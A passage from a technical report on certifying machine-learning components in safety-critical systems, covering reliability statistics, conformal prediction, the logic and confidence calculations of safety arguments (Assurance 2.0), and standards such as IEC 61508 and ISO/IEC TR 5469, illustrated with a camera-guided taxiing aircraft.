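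At one picture a second, a total of 0.00033 per picture allows more than one bad estimate an hour. A single bad estimate rarely takes the aircraft off the pavement, so engineers need to analyze the control loop to convert this figure into an accident rate.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. It assumes that the training examples are independent random samples from the same distribution as the data the network receives in operation.

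The simplest bound works by counting possible networks. For any one network fixed in advance, the probability that its error rate on m random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2mε²). Training chooses one of N possible networks after looking at the examples, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and the probability of a misleading result can be up to N times as large. Setting N e^(−2mε²) to 5% gives

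true error ≤ training error + √(ln(20N) / (2m)).

For the full-size TaxiNet, with two million parameters of 32 bits each, ln N is about 44 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin added to the training error is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound provides no useful information. Reducing the margin to 1% would take more than 200 billion images. Even a network with 2,000 parameters has a margin of 47% with 100,000 images.

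Tighter bounds exist, for example for compressible networks. Only the number of bits matters in the formula, so if a compression method chosen in advance reduces the large network to 64,000 bits, its margin also falls to 47%. The bound then applies to the compressed version.

Testing on fresh images avoids this problem, because the network is fixed before the test and N = 1. With 10,000 test images, the margin is 1.2%, whatever the size of the network. If the network makes no errors on the test, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its error rate. A certifier therefore has little reason to rely on a generalisation bound when independent test data are available. Such bounds are more useful for studying why training works.

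### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each estimate. For TaxiNet's position estimates, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers collect 999 pictures with known positions that played no part in training.
2. They calculate the network's error on each picture and sort the errors by size.
3. They take the 990th smallest error, say 0.8 metres.
4. In operation, they report each estimate as "within 0.8 metres of the true position".

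This statement has at least a 99% probability of being correct for a new picture, provided that the picture comes from the same source as the 999. The new picture's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, and the statement fails only if that error is among the ten largest. The guarantee does not depend on the network's size or accuracy, though an inaccurate network will have wide margins. If the margin exceeds the 0.5 metres that the controller can tolerate, the network does not meet its requirement.

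The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the pictures carries no information about their errors. Pictures from one run violate this assumption because a shadow stays in view for many pictures in a row. Engineers can instead use whole runs, recording the largest error in each. With 999 runs, the 990th smallest of these errors gives a margin that holds throughout a new run with at least 99% probability.

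Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across all conditions. If 1% of runs take place with the shadow in view, the margin could fail in every one of them and the 99% guarantee would still hold. Engineers can fix this by setting a separate margin for each condition they know about and have enough data on.

With k pictures or runs, the method cannot give a useful guarantee with a failure probability below 1/(k + 1). A guarantee at 10⁻⁹ would therefore take about a billion pictures or runs, which is impractical. Failure-free testing has the same problem.

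### Updates and new places

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini agrees that this is normally wrong but finds the assumption useful as a best case, because developers should not make a claim that fails even under ideal conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, so a developer who wants to rely on test results from before an update needs good reason to believe that the update introduced no new fault. For conventional programs, the small size of a code change can sometimes justify this belief, but retraining may change every weight in a network. Extra training on the crossing runway made TaxiNet less reliable overall.

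Zhao and colleagues calculate how strongly evidence from an old version supports the safety of a new one when the developer is fairly sure that the new version is no worse. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough for the developer with 90% initial confidence to claim human-level safety.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
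|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start. This is because the company began with direct confidence in the old version's safety, while the calculation for the new version uses only a comparison with the old one. If the company has separate grounds for trusting the new version, it should include them in the calculation.

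A verified monitor offers one way to preserve evidence when the network changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant if a safety subsystem without learned parts largely determines it. They call this only a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different mistakes and the monitor may catch fewer of them.

The same calculation applies to a move to a new city, but an operational profile can give a more specific answer. At airport B in the example above, the shadow appears in 20% of the pictures, and the bound rises from 0.00033 to about 0.0021. The old tests are still useful because only the share of pictures in each condition has changed. If the developer tests ten times as many shadow pictures without a failure, the bound at airport B falls to about 0.0003. This works only if, in each condition, the network performs equally well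 at both airports, and if airport B has no conditions that are missing from the table, such as snow.

Engineers can also estimate reliability during operation. Asaadi and colleagues built a statistical model that uses the camera images and the network's estimates to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. It divides the true position into nine bands, seven of them within the limit. The model is designed to treat all nine bands as equally likely when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. The calculated probability would then be 7/9, or 78%, even though the model has no useful information about the position. A monitor that uses such a model needs a threshold well above 78%, or a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

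Developers can limit the risk from missing evidence by expanding operations in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. For example, under the formula for an ignorant observer, after 10,000 failure-free hours the next 1,000 have a 91% probability of also being failure-free. If they are, the following stage can be slightly longer at the same risk. A 9% chance of failure would be far too high if a failure could kill someone, so early stages also need a safety driver, a low speed or an empty taxiway to limit the consequences.

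## Judging whether the argument holds

The developer of the taxiing aircraft now has hazard studies, proofs, a monitor and failure statistics, each supporting one premise of the safety argument. A certifier still has to judge whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Safety researchers disagree about how much of this judgement formal logic or calculation can replace.

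### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion. It is sound if the premises are also true. In the taxiing argument, G2 is the claim that all of an aircraft's wheels are on the pavement when it is within 2 metres of the centreline, and G3 is the claim that the aircraft stays within that distance. Together they guarantee G1, that the aircraft stays on the pavement. At an airport with taxiways too narrow for G2 to be true, the argument would still be valid but would be unsound.

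A step is deductive if its premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. Test results give only inductive support to G5, the claim that the network's estimates are accurate, because the next picture may differ from all the tested ones. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon describes an inductive step that he finds in most safety arguments. Its premises are that engineers identified hazards adequately and manage every hazard they identified, and its conclusion is that they manage all hazards. An accident involving a hazard that nobody identified would refute that conclusion.

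Changing the first premise to "engineers identified all hazards" makes the step deductive. Graydon objects that this only moves the uncertainty into the premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, still insist on deductive steps. They argue that if the premises only suggest the conclusion, the step is either fallacious or missing a premise, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. The change does not reduce the uncertainty, but it is worth making because a critic can attack "engineers identified all hazards" directly, for example by pointing to the crossing runway.

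### Writing the argument in formal logic

In 2010, Rushby proposed translating suitable parts of a safety argument into formal logic, so that a proof checker can test the reasoning. For the taxiing aircraft, let A mean that the network's estimates stay within their tolerances, N that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the line, W that the pavement is wide enough, and P that the aircraft stays on it. The main claims become:

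- G4, about the controller: A → N
- G5, about the network: A
- G6, about the monitor: not A → N
- G2, about the pavement: W
- The top step: (N and W) → P

A checker can derive P from these immediately. Rushby later suggested that reviewers explore an argument by removing premises and rerunning the checker. Without G5, P still follows, because G4 covers accurate estimates and G6 covers inaccurate ones. Without G6, P follows from G4 and G5. The proof fails only if both G5 and G6 are missing. A reviewer can then see that the network's accuracy and the monitor are each a backup for the other, which the arrows in the GSN diagram did not show.

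Experts still have to judge whether each premise is true, and Rushby wanted to save their time for that. He had some grounds to expect mistakes in the reasoning too, since theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own verification proofs.

A checker cannot detect that one symbol has two meanings. Graydon demonstrates this with a short program stating that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are adjacent to rivers, and that anything in a category is adjacent to whatever the category is adjacent to. The program "proves" that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The taxiing argument could contain a similar mistake. The proof behind G4 requires heading errors of at most 1.6 degrees, but G5 in the original diagram allows 2 degrees. If an engineer writes A for both, the checker accepts the argument even though G5 is too weak.

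Greenwell and colleagues reviewed three safety arguments in 2006 and found 45 fallacies. The table gives their counts, as Graydon reports them, with illustrative examples.

| Fallacy | Number found | Example for the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons for a claim | 16 | "The estimates are accurate because small pixel changes hardly affect them" |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | "The aircraft tracks the centreline", with no distance given |
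| Omission of key evidence | 5 | No test pictures from the crossing runway |
| Red herring | 5 | Full structural coverage of the network's program |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | "It works in the morning, so it works all day" |
| Wrong conclusion | 3 | "It stays near the line, so it will not hit anything" |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | "Every component is safe, so the aircraft is safe" |

One group of researchers had cited this review as evidence that safety arguments need formal checking. Graydon replies that none of the seven kinds is strictly a formal fallacy, meaning one that a program could detect from the argument's form alone. A checker would accept the rule "if engineers reviewed the code and the unit tests passed, the program meets its deadlines" just as it would accept a sensible rule. Three arguments are a small sample, but they are the only evidence he found on this point in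 the proposals for formalisation. Writing down such a rule does help people see that it is wrong, but Claims-Arguments-Evidence offers the same benefit in plain English.

Graydon's survey covers twenty papers that propose formalising safety or similar arguments. Eleven of the papers would put all or part of the content into symbolic logic. None offers substantial evidence that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that fewer people can read the arguments. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use them, for example when an operator wants to change a procedure, and many of them never learned formal logic.

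Both sides would accept experiments as evidence. Rushby acknowledged that the value of formalisation depends on how often real safety cases contain invalid reasoning, and called for trials. Graydon suggests asking one group of reviewers to check an argument for all fallacies and another to check it only for those a machine cannot find. The difference in time would show how much work an automated checker saves, and the formal fallacies the first group missed would show whether it improves the result. Researchers should also measure how long the translation takes and how well different professions understand the formal version. If mistakes caused by misunderstanding the formal version outnumber those the checker finds, formalisation could make systems less safe.

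### The blocks of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence that keeps the claims in ordinary language and restricts the steps to five kinds of block. Engineers carry out any complicated proof outside the argument and bring in the result as evidence. The remaining reasoning is so simple that checking its validity amounts to checking the shape of the diagram.

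| Block | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "The aircraft taxis safely" becomes "The aircraft stays on the pavement" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else | A claim about the aircraft becomes a claim about a model of it |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Works out a claim from its subclaims | An overall failure rate from the rates in each kind of weather |
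| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it is | A test report supports "The network passed 4,100 tests" |

A block can have a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. If engineers divide a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that they listed every hazard and considered combinations of hazards. In logic, a side-claim is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby separate it because doubts about a step are often about its conditions.

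A sound argument must also be indefeasible, which means its developers have considered all credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no new information would change the decision. Developers can then stop looking for objections, but nobody can test whether an argument meets this standard, so its value depends on how well they searched. A careful team that had never seen the camera's pictures at noon might honestly have judged TaxiNet's case indefeasible.

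### A network proof and its defeaters

Evidence enters an Assurance 2.0 case in two steps. The first supports a claim about something measured, and the second uses it to support a claim about something useful. Suppose engineers connect an image generator to the taxiing network and verify the two together. The argument could be:

- Useful claim: On the aircraft, the network estimates the position to within 0.5 metres for every picture in the ODD.
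  - Substitution block
    - Side-claim: The verifier's result is correct. The generator can produce every picture in the ODD from the correct position. The aircraft uses the verified network, and rounding shifts its estimates by less than 1 centimetre.
    - Measured claim: A verifier reported a proof that the estimate is within 0.49 metres for every picture the generator can produce.
      - Evidence incorporation block
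        - Evidence: The verifier's output, with the network, the generator and the settings.

Hardly anyone would dispute the measured claim. The difficulties are in the side-claim, and a critic can record each one as a defeater, a specific reason why that claim might be wrong.

| Defeater | How engineers could respond |
|---|---|
| The generator never draws the aircraft's shadow | Retrain the generator and repeat the proof, or exclude sunny afternoons from the ODD |
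| Camera noise makes real pictures differ slightly from generated ones | Prove a smaller error and keep the difference as a margin |
| The generator draws the line in the wrong place | Compare its pictures with photographs from surveyed positions |
| The verifier has a bug | Check the proof with a separate program |
| The aircraft's computer rounds differently | Bound the effect of rounding on that computer |
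| The developer has retrained the network | Compare the installed weights with the verified ones |

Engineers can support a defeater with its own argument, and they can challenge it with another defeater. For example, if an independent checker confirms the proof, engineers can use this to refute the suspicion about a bug. The refuted defeater stays in the file so that the next reviewer with the same suspicion finds the answer.

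If engineers confirm a defeater or have not yet investigated it, the claim it casts doubt on becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on that claim. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a network may estimate positions accurately in shadow even if the proof does not cover shadows.

Under this strict rule, a block needs all its subclaims, so one open defeater under G5 leaves the top claim unsupported, even though the formal version showed that G4 and G6 would be enough without G5. The developer would have to rewrite the argument to rely openly on the monitor, which would be an improvement because the certifier would then know how much depends on the monitor.

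Engineers may accept some defeaters as residual doubts if the risk is small enough. They have to consider the number of doubts as well as the size of each. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of code-analysis warnings that people have to review by hand, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

### Automatic checks on meaning

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe a program that checks some of the meaning of an Assurance 2.0 case. It uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that can also draw conclusions from the absence of information. The procedure has four steps:

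1. Engineers label each statement with an object, a property and an environment. "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" has one of each.
2. A plug-in translates the case into a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query.
3. Engineers write further rules about the subject, for example that nothing can be both safe and hazardous.
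4. A solver tries to derive the top claim. If it fails, it runs the opposite query to explain why, for example by listing the unresolved defeaters.

The researchers demonstrated the method on ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones. One rule required every assessment in the case to be complete, and the solver found an incomplete security assessment. Another rule forbade combining reusable arguments written for different assurance levels.

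Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. This is weaker evidence than a count of the mistakes that the solver found and people missed. The method checks more than an argument's form, but somebody has to supply the knowledge it uses. It could detect the mismatch between 1.6 and 2 degrees if the labels contained both numbers and a rule compared them, but it could detect the missing shadow only if somebody had already thought of shadows.

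Language models can supply some of this input. Murugesan and colleagues use them to suggest labels for statements, although they describe the present support as limited. Researchers have also tried using language models to propose defeaters. A poor suggestion wastes only a little of a reviewer's time, so the models can be useful without being very reliable. But a long list of machine-generated defeaters should not convince a certifier that no others exist.

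### Putting a number on confidence

The logical check gives only a yes or no answer. A developer may also want to know which part of an argument is weakest, or whether cheaper evidence would be enough for a less critical system. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) express confidence as a subjective probability that a claim is true. They give examples of harm from both vague words and numbers. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on far too optimistic numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals.

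Confidence in a claim can be high even when the evidence for it is weak. In an example with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a program that has passed its tests and is correct with a probability of 99.49%. Under the same assumptions, the probability before testing was already about 98.5%. A correct program would pass with a probability of 98.53% and an incorrect one with 33.07%, so passing is only about three times as likely for a correct program. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend measuring the weight of evidence with this ratio or a similar one before accepting a claim.

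Once every claim at the bottom has a number, engineers need a way to combine them. Suppose a claim has five subclaims, each with 95% confidence. If the subclaims are independent and all have to be true, multiplication gives

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

The more cautious sum of doubts adds the five doubts of 5%, which gives a lower limit on confidence of 100% − 25% = 75%, regardless of how the subclaims depend on each other.

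In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby offered both calculations. They had already noticed that the results depend only on the claims at the bottom and ignore how the argument connects them. Larger arguments also score badly. With twenty such claims, multiplication gives 36% confidence and summing the doubts leaves none. Deleting one of the five subclaims raises the product from 77% to 81%, so a developer could improve the score by removing the pavement survey. The logical check should prevent this, because without the survey the argument would no longer be deductive. In their December 2025 report, they no longer recommend either method for general use.

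The new method starts from the reasons a claim might be false, called concerns. Each subclaim removes some of these concerns, and the right formula depends on how the concerns are divided among the subclaims.

| Relation between the five subclaims | Calculation | Result at 95% each |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently removes concerns about the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.99997% |
| Each deals with a separate and equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 95% |
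| They all remove the same concerns | Take the highest value | 95% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply, with each confidence assuming that the earlier subclaims are true | 77% |

The last row shows why Bloomfield and Rushby keep multiplication for special cases. In one safety case for an AI system, the developer had to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. The confidences in these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. Multiplying them is correct here because one failed step is enough to miss the deadline, and it gives 22%. For more complicated dependencies, they recommend a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which uncertain quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached.

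The choice of formula affects the result far more than small differences in the inputs do. The same five numbers give a doubt of 23% in one row and about one in three million in another. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply every result by the confidence in the side-claim. This factor is supposed to cover the risk of choosing the wrong relation.

That multiplication can give strange results. In their first example, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate code analysis. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts (5% × 10%) leaves 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the engineers are only 90% confident that the methods are independent, and multiplying by that figure reduces the result to just under 90%. A second piece of favourable evidence has apparently made them less confident than they were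 from testing alone. If the methods are not independent, the testing still justifies 95%, so a better calculation is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

A more serious problem is that the weighted average can overstate confidence in the whole claim. In another example, engineers divide a claim between one hazard, a second hazard and all other cases, which carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk. Their confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to cope with a randomly chosen case, but a safety case usually has to show that the system copes with all of them. The probability that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 80%, because that is the confidence in the third.

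### Counterexamples from NASA

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve earlier methods for calculating confidence. They made small changes to the inventors' examples and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby test their new calculations against three main kinds of counterexample.

The first is an argument with twenty subclaims, nineteen with 95% confidence and one with 5%. The average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would reject the weak subclaim in the logical check, before anyone calculates an average. This answer works at 5% but less well at 70%, where some reviewers might accept the subclaim as true. Engineers should therefore look at the lowest confidence of any subclaim as well as the confidence calculated for the top-level claim.

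The second counterexample changes only how the author divides the claims. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence have an average of 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims, each with 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because an argument usually has natural divisions and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Their own weights are a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original one. But a developer who wants a high score can choose favourable weights.

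In the third case, confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%. Under the earlier method, confidence in the system's safety falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%, which is absurd. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method is clearly better here because it treats completeness as a side-claim and multiplies by the confidence in it, so the result falls from 89.9% to 0.009%.

These replies show that the method avoids some known errors, but not that its numbers match how often claims turn out to be true. Showing that would require comparing many past confidence estimates with what happened later. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers only to supplement the logical check. In surveys and interviews they cite, few practitioners showed much enthusiasm for numerical methods. For now, the calculations are more useful for finding weak parts of an argument than for deciding whether to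 approve an aircraft.

### Do safety cases improve safety?

Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, objects to having engineers argue in a safety case that their system is safe, because confirmation bias will tend to make them look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have them look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and their work had become a paperwork exercise.

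*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) accepts that confirmation bias is a valid concern. It regards sceptical debate as the best defence and uses defeaters to record that debate. Some engineers go further and use eliminative argumentation, which starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. One team has used this approach for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

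Using defeaters systematically answers Leveson's objection in principle, because looking for danger becomes part of writing the case. In practice, a team under pressure can write defeaters that it already knows how to refute. The method protects better against this if people outside the team write the defeaters and decide when a doubt is resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to raise doubts of their own, and note that assessors may commission independent analyses. They also say that the systematic use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation.

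Assurance 2.0 would also make it harder to treat a safety case as paperwork and leave known doubts unresolved, because any open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. But software cannot detect whether someone closed a defeater after investigating it or just to meet a deadline.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, or that the main alternative, following a standard that prescribes particular activities, does so. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a report on a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work, and they describe relying on them as an unplanned experiment. Aviation has an excellent safety record, but this might be due to careful developers who would build safe systems under any rules. A standard that worked for older aircraft may work less well for more autonomous ones.

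Researchers would first have to decide what "work" means. Graydon and Holloway discuss several possibilities. A standard might limit uncertainty about safety, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the power to demand improvements. A safety case could fail in one of these ways and succeed in another. For example, a case full of weak reasoning might still help a certifier notice that the developer had no test pictures taken at noon.

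Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the question, because serious accidents are rare and companies that write safety cases differ from others in many other ways. A controlled experiment would be more practical. Researchers could give several teams the same system with known hazards hidden in it, have some write a conventional safety case and others use defeaters, and count the hazards each team finds. The teams would need experienced engineers, since results from students might not apply to them, and companies would have to provide realistic designs that they normally keep confidential.

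## Industrial safety standards, railways and nuclear plant

Many industries outside aviation regulate safety-related electronics through standards that prescribe development activities. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard, and many sectors have derived their own from it. It covers safety functions, which bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there. For example, a light barrier stops a press when a hand comes near. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with SIL 4 for the greatest risk reduction.

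### What IEC 61508 asks for at each level

Part 3 of the standard covers software and consists largely of tables of techniques. In the 2010 edition, these are the entries that matter most here:

| Stage | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Safety requirements | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Architecture | Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
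| Module testing | Formal verification | – | – | R | R |
| Software verification | Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

R means recommended, HR highly recommended and NR not recommended. A dash means no recommendation either way. A developer who omits an HR technique or uses an NR one has to justify this to the assessor.

The standard lists semi-formal and formal methods as alternatives for requirements, so formal methods are not strictly mandatory even at SIL 4. Assessors may be stricter. The 61508 Association (2023), whose template many assessors can use as a checklist, asks for specification tools or semi-formal methods at SIL 3 and a formal method at SIL 4. It also asks whether the developer used them properly. At SIL 3, for instance, a developer who draws state machines should define their type so that the diagram has only one meaning.

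These entries grade an activity, not the strength of its result. A developer could use a formal method for the requirements by writing "the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the line" as a temporal-logic formula, without proving anything about the network. RVS, a German research group, similarly objects that recommending "formal methods" as one technique is too vague, because the term covers a whole class of techniques. The IEC has since published a more specific document, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), Part 3-2, on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software.

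The 2010 edition is still current. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The planned changes include clearer requirements on formal methods in every phase of software development, with a reference to the 2024 document, so the grades in the table may change.

The entry on artificial intelligence covers only its use to correct faults. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, takes it to mean that the standard advises against any use of AI above SIL 1, but the standard elsewhere describes AI as an efficient support for supervision in systems with diverse channels. The 2010 tables do not address a network that detects people. For the developer of such a network, the greater obstacle is that the other entries assume a program that somebody wrote from a specification.

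### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is guidance and contains no binding requirements. It proposes sorting each use of AI in two ways, first by the role of the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
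|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network decides when a robot must stop for a person |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, unable to make its decisions | A network diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the robot's stopping rules |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
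| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network steers the robot, and a conventional monitor stops it |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network plans maintenance on a separate computer |

Under this scheme, the taxiing network would be at level A1 if the safety case relied on its accuracy, and at level C if the safety claim depended entirely on a conventional monitor. The network's quality still matters at level C, because a bad network triggers the monitor more often.

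The second classification sorts technology by how well engineers can assure it. In class I, existing safety standards are enough. Class II needs additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and engineers can identify them. In class III, nobody knows suitable methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III.

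The evidence a developer needs depends on the combination of class and level. At level D, the usual standards apply to every class, because the evidence concerns the isolation. At all other levels, the usual standards also apply to class I, class II must meet further requirements as well as these standards, and class III has no known route to acceptance. Learning must end before operation except at level D.

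For class II, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. Developers choose desirable properties for each stage, select methods to achieve them, and derive acceptance criteria. They then argue that meeting these criteria satisfies a general principle, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a network that detects workers, the criteria might concern pictures of crouching people, stability under small changes in lighting, and response time on the robot's computer. The overall argument can take the form of an assurance case, a broader term than "safety case" that also includes arguments about other properties.

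The classification gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough. Its entry for class II is "appropriate set of requirements" at every level from A1 to C. The line between classes II and III also depends on whether suitable methods exist, and the developer and the assessor often disagree about that.

An annex reviews the tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and considers all the listed semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams and decision tables, applicable to AI. This is correct but limited, because a state diagram can specify when the robot should stop but not what a person looks like. On formal verification, the annex says "Some level is possible, but hardly possible for the whole AI system", and attributes this to the size of the code. For a camera network, the lack of a specification is at least as serious a problem. Formal verification is more practical for small networks with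 well-defined inputs, as Reluplex's proofs about the collision-avoidance networks show.

Formal analysis could move a component into a better class. According to TR 5469, engineers can sometimes analyse and verify learned parameters after training, and then treat the model as class I. A small network proven to meet a complete specification would be a plausible candidate, but a pedestrian-detection network would not, because it lacks such a specification.

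Adding a human supervisor does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of the report's examples, an automated vehicle drives slowly because of black ice. The driver does not see the ice, cannot explain the slow driving and takes over.

### The unfinished successor

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first two as projects in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the third closed on 11 April 2026. No part is listed as published, so TR 5469 remains the available text.

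The delay affects IEC 61508. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition of Part 1 applies to class I software on its own, but to class II only in combination with TS 22440. If IEC publishes the new edition first, it will refer developers of class II networks to requirements that are not yet final. The draft does allow engineers to apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs any class of AI. A SIL 3 computer can therefore run a network for which nobody has justified any level, so buyers should not assume that the computer's rating covers the network.

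### Machinery and the ExamAI proposal

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) draw on ExamAI, a German project on auditing AI, to argue against adding tables of machine learning techniques to IEC 61508, with stricter techniques at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). An AI technique listed for SIL 3 should be as effective as the conventional techniques listed there, but the standard never states how effective those are. Its numerical targets apply to random hardware faults, and it treats all software faults as systematic.

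They add that trained classifiers commonly err in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases, while a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The comparison is rough because a robot processes many images of a person before it has to stop. One misread image need not be a failed demand, though errors in successive images often share a cause. Even so, the comparison shows that nobody should expect a network alone to reach SIL 4.

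Their alternative is an assurance case with a generic structure:

1. Conventional software could hardly replace the trained model.
2. Other parts of the system limit the consequences of its failures as far as reasonably practicable.
3. The developers have reduced the probability of dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable.
4. The remaining probability meets a stated target.

The third and fourth claims are both needed because a team could do its best and still produce a dangerous detector, or could meet an easy target while ignoring a cheap improvement.

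An assurance case also brings out assumptions that a checklist can hide. For example, a supplier of an infrared worker detector assumes that workers' body heat is visible through their clothes. The robot's manufacturer has to pass this assumption on to the factory, which may have to restrict what people wear. After delivery, measurements called safety performance indicators can show whether such assumptions hold. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse where a run-time monitor checks one condition of this kind, comparing the distance between a moving robot and a person with limits from standards for collaborative robots.

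Industry and safety bodies raised objections to assurance cases at the project's workshop. Two auditors may judge the same argument differently, and few people know both safety engineering and data science. Suppliers may not want to reveal their designs, although hiding them makes it harder for others to find flaws. A checklist can also be quicker and cheaper. Adler and Klaes accept much of this and recommend trial projects, support for standardisation, and closer cooperation between AI and safety specialists. The trials seem the most important, since machinery makers hardly used assurance cases in 2022 and there was little experience to standardise.

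In an article for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, the same researchers advise lawmakers to regulate the top-level safety claims and leave the details to standards and developers. A law that required a particular robustness test, for example, would force every manufacturer to run it even where it added nothing to the safety argument.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, sets safety goals but does not prescribe assurance cases or formal proof. It requires an independent body to assess the conformity of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether a network whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving, and the answer will determine whether many manufacturers need the independent assessment.

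### Railways: from proved signalling to trained eyes

Railways have used formal proof on a large scale for decades. *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes the safety software of the driverless Paris Metro Line 14, which opened in 1998. Engineers wrote an abstract model in a mathematical language called B and refined it in steps until a tool could translate it into about 86,000 lines of code. Each step produced statements to prove, more than 27,000 in all.

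A simplified example shows why signalling suits this method. Suppose the safety property is that no section of track is reserved for two trains at once, and the program may reserve a section only if it is free. If the property holds before a reservation, it also holds afterwards, because the new reservation is the only one for that section. If the property holds at the start, it therefore always holds. The proof uses only quantities that the signalling system stores.

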